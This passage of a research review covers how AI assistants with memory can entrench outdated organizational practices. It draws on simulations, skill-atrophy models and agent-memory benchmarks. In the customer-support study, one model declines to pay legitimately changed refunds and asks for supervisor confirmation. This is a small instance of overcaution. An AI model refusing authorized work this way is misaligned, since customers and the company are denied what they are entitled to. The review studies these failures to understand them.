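Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion through argument rather than simulation. People develop different ways of doing a task because they deal with the world directly and reason about what they find, whereas machine learning relies on formal statistical analysis. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that when machine learning takes over decisions, an organization risks losing both diversity in its routines and knowledge of why they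 work and where they apply. Both losses would worsen the myopia of learning that Levinthal and March described.

Balasubramanian, in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a company with 100 applications for one job. A person might take days to pick the five best candidates. A model trained on similar past decisions takes seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who does not fit its statistical pattern. When one model makes every choice, the company also loses the chance to compare different ways of judging applicants, a loss that cannot be seen in any single rejection. If twenty recruiters had each read applications in their own way, one of them might have discovered that people from an unusual background did well in the job.

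The two papers disagree about where variety comes from. Sturm and colleagues keep the people and add machines that learn independently, which gives the organization another source of ideas. Balasubramanian and colleagues consider machines that work from historical data and take over people's decisions, so the organization loses the ideas those people would have contributed. Both could be right about different systems. In his dissertation, Sturm warns that machines that only imitate and reinforce past human behavior can suppress human exploration until learning on both sides stagnates. He also describes a slower problem. People and machines benefit from exchanging knowledge because they approach problems differently, but each exchange makes them more alike.

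An assistant built on a large language model may follow a team's old records, which fits the pessimistic account, but its underlying model may also lead it to suggest practices from elsewhere. Balasubramanian notes that the 2022 argument did not take generative AI into account. The simulation by Sturm and colleagues appeared in 2021, before such assistants were in use, so neither paper shows which tendency would be stronger.

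### Copying the best firm or choosing from a catalogue

A machine's effect on variety may depend on how people use it. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) compared different ways of learning from a common source in a simulated industry of 100 firms. Each firm consists of 48 yes-or-no decisions, which might include whether to hold stock or whether to sign yearly contracts. Each decision's contribution to a firm's score depends on that choice and on several of the firm's other choices, so a practice that suits one firm can hurt another, even though all firms face the same payoffs.

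A simulation lasts 400 rounds. In each round a firm tries changing one decision and keeps the change if its score rises. When no single change helps, the firm is stuck, although changing several decisions might still raise its score. The firm can learn from others only when it is stuck.

In one arrangement, a stuck firm looks at ten neighbors and copies part of the best one's configuration without checking whether that part suits it. In another, it consults a shared catalogue of practices, which the program fills with sets of decisions that two or more of the ten best distinct configurations share. A firm can calculate how each of up to ten practices would change its own score and adopt the best.

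Almirall and Tucci measured diversity as the share of firms with distinct configurations. Over the last 200 rounds, with no disruption, copying the best neighbor reduced that share by 0.140, to 0.839, while choosing locally from the catalogue reduced it by 0.060, to 0.915. At round 200, neither arrangement had found a detectably better configuration. By round 400 the industry with the catalogue was ahead, so the benefit of preserving variety appeared late. The arrangements differ in where practices come from, how the program packages them and whether firms evaluate them, so the comparison cannot show which difference preserved diversity.

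Almirall and Tucci also ran a version of the model that bears on overriding people who want to do things differently. Firms had to adopt the most widely supported practice in the catalogue instead of the one that suited them best. The best score in the industry fell by 0.0099, compared with final best scores of about 0.71 to 0.74. Surprisingly, the firms became less alike. The average number of decisions on which two firms differed rose from 18.1 to 22.6, because each firm repaired the poor fit in its own way.

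A company could see the same pattern if an assistant imposed a standard procedure and every department invented its own workaround. The variety of workarounds would not show that people were free to choose. The buyer who wants the controller's check for one supplier has the kind of local reason that a rule based on popularity leaves out. The model's firms have an advantage over her because they can calculate exactly what a practice will do for them before they adopt it.

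### Popular practices after a disruption

At round 200, Almirall and Tucci disrupted some of the simulated industries by redrawing the payoffs. In the most extreme case they redrew all of them, so nothing firms had learned about good combinations still held. Immediately afterwards, 93.4 percent of the practices in the catalogue still recurred among the leading firms, but choosing from the catalogue had almost no advantage over random changes of the same size and frequency. Its advantage in improving firms' average scores fell from 0.0210 before the disruption to 0.00007 afterwards.

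The practices stayed common because payoffs changed at once, before the firms had time to respond. This partly reflects when Almirall and Tucci took the measurement, but it also shows a weakness in any store that treats frequency as evidence. The manufacturer's records, for example, contained just as many approvals after the new purchasing software had made them unnecessary.

In the model, the program rebuilt the catalogue every round from the firms that were currently doing best, so the advantage of using it became positive again within about five rounds and approached its old level within twenty. Almirall and Tucci then made the program keep part of the old catalogue. This raised the average score by 0.0013 when payoffs were unchanged. After a complete disruption, it lowered the average by 0.0038 but did not reduce the best score that any firm reached. That drop is small next to average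 scores of around 0.68 in the undisrupted runs, but it isolates the harm done by old entries, which is the part most like an assistant's memory.

A real assistant would probably recover more slowly than the rebuilt catalogue. The simulated firms observe their own scores every round, and the catalogue draws on the highest-scoring firms. The purchasing team has no such score for the approval step, so its assistant could keep retrieving outdated orders for years.

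A disruption can also help organizations that are stuck. In the least diverse industry, a complete disruption raised the number of improving changes per firm from 12.69 to 23.78, and the best score from 0.7108 to 0.7160. In the most diverse industry, it lowered the best score from 0.7402 to 0.7317 because firms there had more useful knowledge to lose, but that score was still higher than the least diverse industry's. A company whose departments all work alike might therefore benefit from a disruption, but it would have done better to keep some variety from the start.

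These results concern an industry of independent firms, and Almirall and Tucci mention AI only as an analogy. Applying the results inside one company means treating departments as firms. But departments share software, budgets and a chief executive, and a practice that suits one may cause trouble for another. A company can also order everyone to drop a practice, which nobody in the simulated industry can do.

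### When assistance replaces practice

Two models published in 2026 are about whether people could still adopt a different practice when there is one to learn from. A company may know that a better practice exists but be unable to use it because its staff have stopped exercising the skills that a change requires.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a worker, firm or research team with a stock of adaptive capacity, z, between 0 and 1. Exploratory work, such as diagnosing a problem oneself or testing alternatives, builds the stock up. Routine work lets it run down. If s is the amount of exploratory work, capacity changes at the rate

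ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z,

where η sets how fast exploration builds capacity and ρ how fast capacity decays without it. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, so that people with little capacity find it hard to rebuild. They may have no mentor left to ask, for instance.

The model represents AI assistance with the equation s = s₀ − αa, where s is the amount of exploration, s₀ is the amount without AI, a is how intensively people use AI, and α is how much exploration each unit of use displaces. α is positive for an assistant that gives finished answers, but it may be negative for one that suggests competing explanations and leaves people to judge them, because this leads them to explore more.

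The table applies Battu's equation with his illustrative settings (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85). The value α = 0.60 is also his, and this report adds α = −0.10 to show the opposite case. Each row shows the level where capacity settles if it starts high.

| Effect of assistance on exploration | Intensity of use (a) | Exploration (s) | Long-run capacity (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
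| Displaces it (α = 0.60) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Displaces it (α = 0.60) | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Aids it (α = −0.10) | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The model has a tipping point between AI-use intensities of 0.5 and 0.6. Once exploration drops below 0.50, people lose capacity faster than they can rebuild it, whatever level they start from. If the sign of α is reversed, the same intensity of use leaves them slightly more capable than they were without AI. The sudden collapse also depends on Battu's assumption about γ. If γ were between 0 and 1, people with little capacity would rebuild it relatively easily, and the recovery would be smooth.

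Battu connects capacity to entrenchment by treating a routine as a valley that an organization has to climb out of. The chance of escape depends roughly on e^(−c/z), where z is capacity and c grows with the height of the barrier. Halving capacity squares that factor, so one in a hundred becomes one in ten thousand. The organization may still carry out its existing routine as well as ever. For example, a purchasing team could process orders faster each year and discover only when a supplier failed that nobody knew how to arrange a different kind of contract.

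Removing the assistant may not restore the capacity people have lost. In Battu's model, if capacity is below a threshold when people stop using AI, it keeps falling toward zero unless retraining or another deliberate intervention restores it. With the settings in the table, however, that threshold is about 0.05, so the model's most alarming result would occur only after a long decline in which people lost nearly all their capacity.

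*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models one worker's skill and the person who decides how much of her work AI does. Her skill moves toward her full potential multiplied by the share of work she does unassisted, so if she uses AI for half her work, she ends up with half her potential skill. Her output depends on her remaining skill and on two kinds of gain from AI. One is the same whoever uses the tool, as in drafting a report from a template. The other grows with the user's judgment, as in advising a client on strategy.

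With the settings from Caosun and Aral's main illustration, a worker without AI produces 1 unit. If a tool has a skill-neutral gain of 1, a well-informed decision-maker who discounts the future at the model's rate would give AI an eighth of the work. Output would rise to 1.11, then fall to 0.98 as the worker's skill declined. The decision-maker would accept this long-run loss because the early gains outweigh it. If the skill-neutral gain were 1.5, the best choice would be to give AI three-eighths of the work. Output would start at 1.42 and settle at 1.05, still above the level without AI, although the worker would keep only 62.5 percent of her skill.

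Caosun and Aral use "trap" only for cases where the worker ends up worse off than if the company had never adopted AI. This can happen when a manager cares mainly about the next few quarters, or ignores what the worker's skill is worth to her elsewhere. They also found that when AI's benefit depends little on expertise, experienced workers can reach their full potential while novices lose their skill entirely.

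All of this depends on whether work done with an assistant is assumed to count as practice. In Caosun and Aral's model it never does, so they assume the loss of skill and derive when a decision-maker will accept it and who bears it. Battu leaves the question open, and the answer determines whether AI raises or lowers people's ability to change. The outcome in the invented example of the competency trap also depended on whether the assistant helped people learn the new practice.

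Some evidence supports the pessimistic premise. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centers that introduced an AI tool for detecting growths in the bowel. When doctors performed colonoscopies without the tool, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of them in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent in the three months after. This before-and-after comparison suggests that skill can fade quickly, but not that every kind of assistance has this effect. The tool only detects growths and does not store an organization's habits.

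Catrinescu extends the April 2026 version of Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. Some senior knowledge is specific to the firm, such as its regulator's habits or the reasons for decisions made years ago, and no AI vendor can supply it. Juniors can acquire senior judgment only on tasks the tool does not cover, and those tasks become fewer. In the main version of the model, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5 percent by 2035. Its capacity for work the tool does not cover falls much further, by 41 to 79 percent between 2035 and 2050.

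The dates deserve little weight, because Catrinescu chose the pace of adoption without a measurement of how fast AI absorbs senior knowledge. The order of events is more useful. A company that watches only its output would notice the loss late. In the purchasing case, the first sign might come after the controller retires, when a new manager asks whether the approval step is safe to drop and nobody left in the company can answer, even though the assistant can describe the step perfectly.

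### A simulated firm over fifty years

Most of the organizations described so far consist of a few equations or rules, but in *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) language models play the members of a company, argue with each other and keep written lessons. The company has sixteen roles, including a chief executive, researchers and a Red Team assigned to attack every proposal. It passes through nine technological eras, from office networks in 1990 to AI agents in 2040, and must decide in each what business to be in.

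Each era begins with a briefing limited to facts known at the time. Three departments propose strategies, the Red Team criticizes them, and the board decides. For the six eras that begin between 1990 and 2020, a judge then reveals what happened and scores the decision. The judge, which is also a language model, adds lessons to a file called the Playbook. From the second era on, every department must cite or argue against one of its lessons.

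Ghosh ran the whole history four times, producing 24 eras scored against real events. In all 24, the judge scored the company higher for recognizing the coming change than for choosing where to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In the run with the fullest records, a department identified hypertext and an index across networks as important in 1990, but the board chose to build an email gateway. In 1996 the company funded research into ranking web pages by users' clicks, but it built a service for exchanging business documents instead and ended the research in 1998.

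The boards kept choosing options within reach of their existing assets, much as Levinthal and March would expect of a human company. If this result holds up, an assistant that tells a team about a better practice may do little to prevent entrenchment while the team, or the assistant itself, keeps choosing whatever fits the current way of working.

The Playbook's contents also seemed to matter. In three runs it held mainly lessons about technology, markets, buyers or regulation, and the company changed its identity at all eight transitions between eras. In the fourth run it held fifteen lessons about how to validate an idea, such as measuring a baseline and finding a paying customer before building anything. That company changed identity at only three of eight transitions, each time extending the same method to a neighboring business. Everyone kept arguing within the procedure described in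 the company's memory, although the memory contained no instruction against changing identity.

The rules required every company to reinvent itself unless it could justify keeping its business. A company that changed identity eight times may therefore only have been following instructions, so the changes don't prove good judgment.

The fourth company also had the most persistent critic. Its Red Team kept its own context from one era to the next and set numerical conditions for stopping each project, such as fewer than three of ten support managers confirming that they had a recurring problem. Every board adopted these conditions. The company ran small manual pilots for fifty simulated years and never built a product. The judge still gave it the highest average score for the historical eras, partly because the scoring rewarded discipline and did not measure whether the company had reached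 the valuable part of the market.

This is a reason to doubt that a permanent dissenter would protect an organization from bad routines. A critic that attacks every new proposal but never questions doing nothing protects whatever the company already does. Ghosh's first run logged dissent at every board meeting, and its final review found that each of the first eight eras included objections that later proved right. But nobody counted the objections that proved wrong, so the record does not show how often the company should have listened.

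These findings are suggestive at best. The four runs were not a controlled comparison, since they used two language models and organized the roles differently. The later runs probably had access to records of the first, and one reused the first run's company names and strategies. In every run the same model played the company and scored it, so the gap between foresight and commitment is a difference between two scores the model gave its own work. In the fourth run, the model wrote the board's decisions and then scored them within a single context.

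The models also had information about how history turned out. Scores rose in later eras, which could reflect learning from the Playbook or greater knowledge of recent decades. Within runs, the judge's marks for avoiding hindsight tended to be lower when the overall score was higher, with a correlation of −0.58. In one run, the 2020 decision described a language model much like GPT-3, which came out five months after the simulated date. A person who also knew the later history wrote that decision during a service outage.

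The findings about memory and the critic share another weakness, because both depend on the fourth run. The Playbook's lessons about validation may have kept the company in place in that run, or the Red Team's conditions may have done so and then filled the Playbook with those lessons. Ghosh released software that can run the company without a Playbook or without a Red Team, which could separate these explanations, but did not use it for the four runs.

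## Controlled tests of AI agents that reuse past work

The simulated organizations in March's model and its successors learn by rules that a researcher wrote. Since 2025, researchers have given working AI agents a store of past tasks and measured how the agents used it. Agents tend to imitate the cases they retrieve, including any mistakes, so their results depend heavily on which cases the store keeps. Most of these tests follow one agent through at most a few thousand short tasks with known right answers. None includes departments, office politics or a practice that people have grown attached to. The tests can therefore show how an assistant might come to repeat an outdated practice, but not whether a company would then keep that practice longer.

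### How an agent reuses a case

A case in agent memory consists of a request and what the agent did about it. When a new request arrives, software finds the few stored requests closest to it in meaning and adds those cases to the prompt as worked examples. After the agent handles the request, the software may store the new case and may delete old ones.

At the manufacturer, a request to buy $3,000 worth of bearings might bring up four earlier orders for machine parts. If all four went to the controller, the model has no example of an order that skipped that step.

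In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that work this way. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified types of attack from network traffic. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency experience-following. It also appeared when they ran the driving agent on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

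Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove imitation. Tests that altered the memory are better evidence. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new. An agent that stored all of its own work also fell further behind over time, compared with a version whose stored work they had replaced with correct answers. They call this error propagation, in which an agent retrieves a faulty case, repeats the fault and stores the result, leaving two faulty cases in memory that later searches can retrieve.

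### Choosing what to store and what to delete

Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for storing new examples in three agents. Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
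| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work checked against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they stored every new record than when they stored none. Storing only checked successes more than doubled the health-records agent's accuracy and left it with 1,012 records instead of 2,411. This is strong evidence that well-chosen memory helps, but the check was unusually good because the researchers compared each output with an answer they already had, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. When a language model did the checking, the driving agent did worse than with its original examples.

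Deleting old records also helped when the checking was reliable. One rule deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the work done with it was poor on average. For the health-records agent, which scored each task 1 or 0, the threshold was an average of 0.7, so a record used in two successes and three failures (an average of 0.4) would be deleted. This rule raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on health records, from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks, and by about one point in driving. Adding a second rule, which deleted records the agent had stopped retrieving, left the health-records agent with 248 records and an accuracy of 42.9 percent. But when the language model judged the work, the first rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, apparently because it deleted useful examples.

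To test how agents with memory handle change, the researchers sorted the health-records and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and ran the groups one after another, so the work changed abruptly twice. Performance generally stayed close to its level with mixed tasks, and a driving agent that stored only checked successes did slightly better than the comparison agent that faced no such change. On health records, using both deletion rules worked better than using only the first.

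However, only the mix of tasks changed in this test. The right answer to each task stayed the same, as if the purchasing team had moved from buying parts to buying software under the same rules. In entrenchment, by contrast, the orders look the same but the old way of handling them no longer makes sense.

Selective storage also depends on what counts as success. A reviewer who checks only whether orders were completed would approve every order that went through the controller, and the assistant would keep hundreds of supposedly successful examples that include a useless step. The filter would remove them only if the company also counted the two lost days against them.

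### Rules that come back after deletion

Many agents also store abstractions, which are rules, summaries or skills inferred from past cases. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty abstraction might return after it is deleted, a problem the paper calls error reproduction. Suppose the purchasing assistant wrongly infers from old orders that anything above $2,000 needs the controller's approval. It applies that rule to the next hundred such orders, and their records show a hundred approvals. An administrator then deletes the rule but leaves the records. The next time the assistant looks for lessons in them, it finds the hundred approvals and infers the same rule again.

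Their evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. They then traced each rule back to the rules that had been in the agent's prompt during the work it came from. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But the same pattern could arise if the agent retrieved certain rules more often on hard tasks, where it was less likely to succeed anyway. The paper also does not report how many rules each group contained.

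The remedy they propose, called Anti-Persistence, keeps records of cases and their outcomes but discards every inferred rule after one task. For each new task the agent can use its records in four ways. It can read them as they are, extract a pattern of actions from the successes, draw up a broader strategy from the successes, or write a list of warnings from the failures. It chooses the option with the highest score,

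average past reward + c√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of similar past tasks it consults, n is how many of those used the option, and c sets how much weight the second term gets. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, less a small charge for any extra call to the model. In the paper's worked example N is 10 and c is 0.5. Warnings had earned an average of 0.65 in two attempts and score 1.19, while patterns had earned 0.10 in four attempts and score 0.48, so the agent writes warnings.

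The second term makes the agent explore by trying options it has rarely used, but these options are different ways of reading the records, not of doing the work. If every stored order went to the controller, all four options would draw on orders that went there.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on household chores, online shopping and elementary science experiments, all simulated in text. They used three models with downloadable weights: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. After ten rounds of 50 training tasks, they measured success on tasks the agents had not practiced. Across the nine combinations of model and task type, Anti-Persistence had an average success rate of 59.9 percent. Agents that kept only records averaged 53.5 percent, those that kept only rules 49.0 percent, and those that kept both 49.3 percent. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on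 average.

It came first in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma. On household chores, an older method called Reflexion scored 98.0 percent to its 97.3 percent, and on science experiments, keeping both records and rules scored 56.3 percent to its 54.1 percent. These margins are small, but stored rules seem to have been useful in the second case.

A narrower comparison isolates the effect of discarding guidance. Agents in both columns below wrote guidance in the same way and differed only in whether they then discarded it or stored it for later tasks.

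| Model and task | Success when rules were discarded (%) | Success when rules were stored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding rules hurts performance when the rules are good. On 30 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 percent of the time without rules, 40 percent with correct rules that GPT-5.5 had written beforehand, and 20 percent with incorrect ones. Correct rules helped far more than incorrect ones hurt. Keeping only the new rules that passed a check by GPT-5.5 had mixed results. The success rate of a shopping agent that relied on stored rules rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent, but adding the screened rules to an Anti-Persistence agent lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

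Discarding rules would solve only part of the purchasing team's problem, because the assistant could still infer the approval step from the old orders every morning. But it would be working from dated cases, which might include a few orders without approval, rather than from a flat statement that orders go to the controller.

### Memory that an agent keeps rewriting

An agent can keep its conclusions and revise them after every task, which researchers call consolidation. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that consolidation can make an agent worse at problems it could already solve.

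One experiment used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver sees a few examples of one colored grid turning into another and must work out the rule. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. The researchers then had it go through the same set repeatedly, updating its notes after each puzzle with the correct solution in front of it. By the tenth round it solved only about half of them. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the decline came from the way it updated its notes and not from bad evidence.

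The result held across ten runs of the experiment on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory and 38.5 percent after ten rounds of memory updates. Without memory, GPT-5.4 had solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts, but with the rewritten notes it never solved 13 of them.

To find the cause of the damage, Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its notes. The accuracies below were measured after 400 updates in a longer run.

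| How the agent maintained its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its notes | 43.2 |
| Added notes with the old ones in view, but never edited or deleted any | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited any | 64.0 |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no notes | 76.6 |

The 20-point difference between adding notes with and without the old ones visible matters for entrenchment because an agent that reads its earlier conclusions lets them shape what it concludes from new evidence. An early misreading can therefore persist even if nobody edits the notes. If the purchasing assistant decides in its first week that the controller prevents overspending, it may treat the next year's orders as further confirmation.

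The agents grouped tasks that had little in common, and when they saw only a narrow range of examples, their notes failed on simple variations. They also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Levitt and March made a similar point about routines, which preserve a conclusion but not the events behind it. For example, an agent might shorten "large orders go to the controller until the purchasing software can block overspending" to "large orders go to the controller", and it has another chance to lose the condition each time it condenses its notes. In a simulated web shop, one faulty note led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something. Removing that note raised its success rate.

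Newer models did better, but their performance still declined. Zhang and colleagues gave a general coding agent full control over its own notes and ran it on four models.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score with memory (%) | Score after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved at first, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points better at the end than without memory. A company that tried such an assistant for a month could therefore see a real improvement and have no warning of the later decline.

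Raw records were a good alternative to rewritten notes, though not always the better one. On household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 percent of the time without memory, 90 percent with all its raw records in the prompt, and between 58 and 85 percent with four kinds of rewritten notes. On the simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better with raw records (66 percent) than without memory (68 percent), but reached 74 percent with one of the note-writing methods. A large company also can't put ten years of orders into every prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the records as evidence and summarizing them only occasionally. When they let agents choose, the agents mostly kept raw cases and wrote few summaries.

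### Whether agents notice that a memory is out of date

An agent can accurately remember something that is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. The researchers placed both remarks in a long history of other conversations and asked three kinds of question. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumed the old fact, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third was a request for help with a task that depends on the change, such as planning the week's commute.

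| System | Direct question (%) | Question that assumes the old fact (%) | Task that depends on the change (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized that a fact was outdated when asked about it directly, but accepted the same fact when a question assumed it. People at work often ask questions that assume such facts. A buyer who has not heard that the company dropped the approval will ask the assistant to draft the note to the controller without asking whether the approval still applies. An assistant with this weakness will draft the note even if the announcement is in its memory.

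The models also did worse when a change in one fact undermined a different one. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92 percent when both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, and 69 percent when it had to work out the consequence for a different fact. The controller's approval is an example of the second case, since someone had to work out that the new purchasing software made it unnecessary.

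Chao and colleagues closely examined LightMem, an existing memory system. Its search returned the newer remark for 77.5 percent of the questions that assumed the old fact, but even then, 99 percent of the answers were wrong. When the newer remark first arrived, LightMem had often found the older one, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those older entries for updating.

As each new remark arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, compares it with directly and indirectly related memories and marks each old entry as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, well ahead of far stronger models without it. It scored only 37.5 percent when it had to apply the changed information in open-ended tasks.

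*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) addresses that remaining problem using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Its system has the model draft an answer, lists facts about the user that have changed, and checks the draft against each of them, including those the draft doesn't mention. The system accepts a proposed change only if it can point to an older and a newer entry in the right order. On the STALE scenarios, drafts based on retrieval alone scored 39.5 percent and the audited answers scored 73.6 percent. An earlier version of the audit without the check on dated entries scored 68.6 percent, so most of the gain came from the rest of the audit. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system did not improve results.

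An assistant that looks for outdated facts can also become tiresome. The full system altered 80 percent of answers in which nothing was out of date, mostly by adding a question to check whether something was still true. When Sun and He limited it to correcting facts it had found to be outdated, it altered 3 percent of those answers and still scored 72.3 percent. A company might choose differently between the two versions than a user planning a commute would. Asking "does the controller still need to see these?" once a year could be more useful to the company than any of the corrections, though asking it on every order would be maddening.

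These scenarios concern one person's daily life and are designed to hide the change. Companies often announce new rules, which should make the change easier to detect. But a company's files may contain hundreds of copies of the old rule, rather than the single copy in each scenario.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) came closer to office work by testing agents' actions in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Some tasks required a fact from an earlier session, such as a refund the customer had agreed to. Without memory, the agents completed none of these tasks. With memory, they completed 55 to 100 percent of the simplest ones. This is the clearest demonstration that memory can be useful, although agents without it were bound to fail because the researchers had made sure the required facts were available nowhere else.

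The agents had trouble when a fact changed between sessions. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with several kinds of memory. Agents that searched past conversations by similarity acted on the latest fact between 30 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of work. The search returned the old and new values together without marking which was current. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1 mini, the agent was shown the right value in 55 cases but used it in only 30. Agents whose memory overwrote the old value used the latest fact much more consistently, 70 to 100 percent of the time with a table of facts and 80 to 100 percent with a summary that a language model rewrote after every session. In a customer support check with Claude Sonnet 5, similarity search reached 75 percent and both overwriting methods reached 100 percent.

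This does not necessarily contradict the finding that rewriting ruins memory, because the two experiments tested different kinds of memory. Mishra and Mishra tested whether an agent could remember the latest value of a fact over four to six sessions, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could preserve a method for solving problems through hundreds of updates. Overwriting is appropriate for the name of the current approver but riskier for an account of how and when to seek approval, because each rewrite can drop a condition. A workplace assistant stores both kinds of information, often in the same sentence.

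Mishra and Mishra also measured the harm done by outdated records. When they planted such records at a rate of 30 percent, success fell by 25 percentage points for agents that combined a table of facts with similarity search. The search brought back old values that the table had replaced, so adding the search made the table less reliable.

Even with full transcripts of every session, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 percent of the customer-support tasks with changed facts, while the three main models completed all of them. It recalled the new refund amounts correctly but sometimes declined to pay them and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because nothing in the transcripts except the chat itself showed that anyone had authorized the change. A real company might want this caution, but it would also keep an old rule in force after a legitimate change if the change was recorded only in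 a chat remark.

### Coding assistants that copy old code

The closest measured case of an assistant picking up an outdated practice comes from software development. A company's code shows how its programmers have solved problems, and coding agents read it before adding to it. Researchers can also test the code an agent writes by running it, which they can't do with a purchasing routine.

Some outdated habits come from the model's training rather than the company. Programmers who maintain a shared library of code deprecate a function when they want others to stop using it, often because they have written a better one. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, a 2025 paper on correcting such habits, cites a test in which 37.4 percent of the library functions that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so this figure should not be applied to current models. *Correct Code,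 Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes an evaluation that traced the problem mainly to the age of the training data. People are slow to change too. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites another study, which found that only 22 percent of uses of deprecated functions were ever switched to the replacement.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes a remedy that doesn't change the model. A separate tool holds a list of deprecated functions and their replacements. When the model suggests a function on the list, the tool replaces it and lets the model continue from there. The model still tends to suggest deprecated functions, and each correction adds a delay.

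Models also repeat specific mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on completing code at points where programmers had once made an error. The models produced correct and faulty completions about equally often, and 44 percent of the faulty ones were identical to the historical bug. The models may have seen these bugs in training, so the result does not show that they picked up the bugs from the code they were given to complete.

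Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested that directly, with much newer models, in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave agents the same programming task several times and changed only the security of the project's existing code. If agents wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure, the existing code had to be the reason.

In the first of two experiments, agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Across 96 such tasks, the researchers attacked each finished program to test for vulnerabilities. Compared with an empty folder, insecure applications in the folder reduced the share of programs that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points. In the second experiment, the researchers removed a piece of code from a real open-source project at a spot with a known security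 flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. The average difference between these two conditions was 35.4 points, and the largest was 49.0.

Both experiments tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, and the second also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All five models wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure, so better models still tend to copy. The effect was much larger in the second experiment, where the existing code closely resembled the task, than in the first, where the neighboring applications had different purposes. This difference fits experience-following. Kinds of flaws that could not occur in the new program made little difference.

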